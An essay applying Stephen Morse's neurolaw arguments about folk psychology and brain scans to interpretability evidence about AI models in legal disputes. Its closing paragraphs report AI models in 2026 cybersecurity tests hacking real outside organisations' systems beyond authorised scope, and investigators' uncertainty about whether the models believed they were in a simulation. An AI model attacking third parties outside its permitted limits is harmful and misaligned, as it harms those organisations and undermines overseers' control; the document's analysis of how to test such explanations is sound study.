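The legal scholar Stephen Morse has argued for years that lawyers expect too much of brain science. In *The Status of NeuroLaw* (Morse, 2014), he explains that criminal law relies on "folk psychology", the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs, desires and intentions. A brain scan shows structure and activity, and neurons have no intentions. An expert therefore has to show precisely how the finding bears on a legal question, such as whether the defendant meant to kill.

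Morse says in *Actions Speak Louder than Images* that courts should believe a person's behaviour over a brain scan when the two conflict. He gives the analogy of a patient who moves freely and feels no pain. That patient has no serious back problem, even if a scan shows an abnormal spine. Brain evidence can help decide a case when the behaviour is unclear. He also discusses studies in which people's brains respond differently to faces of another race. If someone with such a response has always treated people fairly, he doubts that the response should matter legally.

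The same reasoning gives a sensible rule for models, with counterfactual test results taking the place of behaviour. Suppose tracing reveals a feature for deprived neighbourhoods that is active when the model processes the parent's file, but no realistic change of address alters the result. The feature is then like the healthy patient's abnormal spine. But if the tests are ambiguous because the address and the local school always change together, tracing may show the court which of them mattered.

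Morse's argument is weaker where the legal question is about the process itself. He can insist on translation because criminal liability depends on what a person did and intended. An American lender, however, has to name the factors that its system actually scored, and a simple scoring program's computation shows directly which factors those were. Translation is a problem only for a neural network, because someone has to establish that a pattern of internal activity amounts to "length of residence".

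Bad faith is harder to apply to a model. Morse holds that machines can cause harm but cannot do wrong, so on his view a model can't act in bad faith, however misleading its letters are. The parent would have to show that people at the municipality knew about the effect of the address and kept using the model. Their emails and test reports would be better evidence of this than any circuit found inside the model.

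People already explain what AI systems do by what the systems believed, and some of these explanations have been wrong. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company first said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company's later assessment contradicted that explanation.

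The UK AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty after a separate test in which models tried to hack third parties. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Investigators could test whether a model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation by replaying the scenario many times, with and without a clear statement that the target is real. If the model attacked just as often with the statement, that mistaken belief would be a poor explanation of its behavior.
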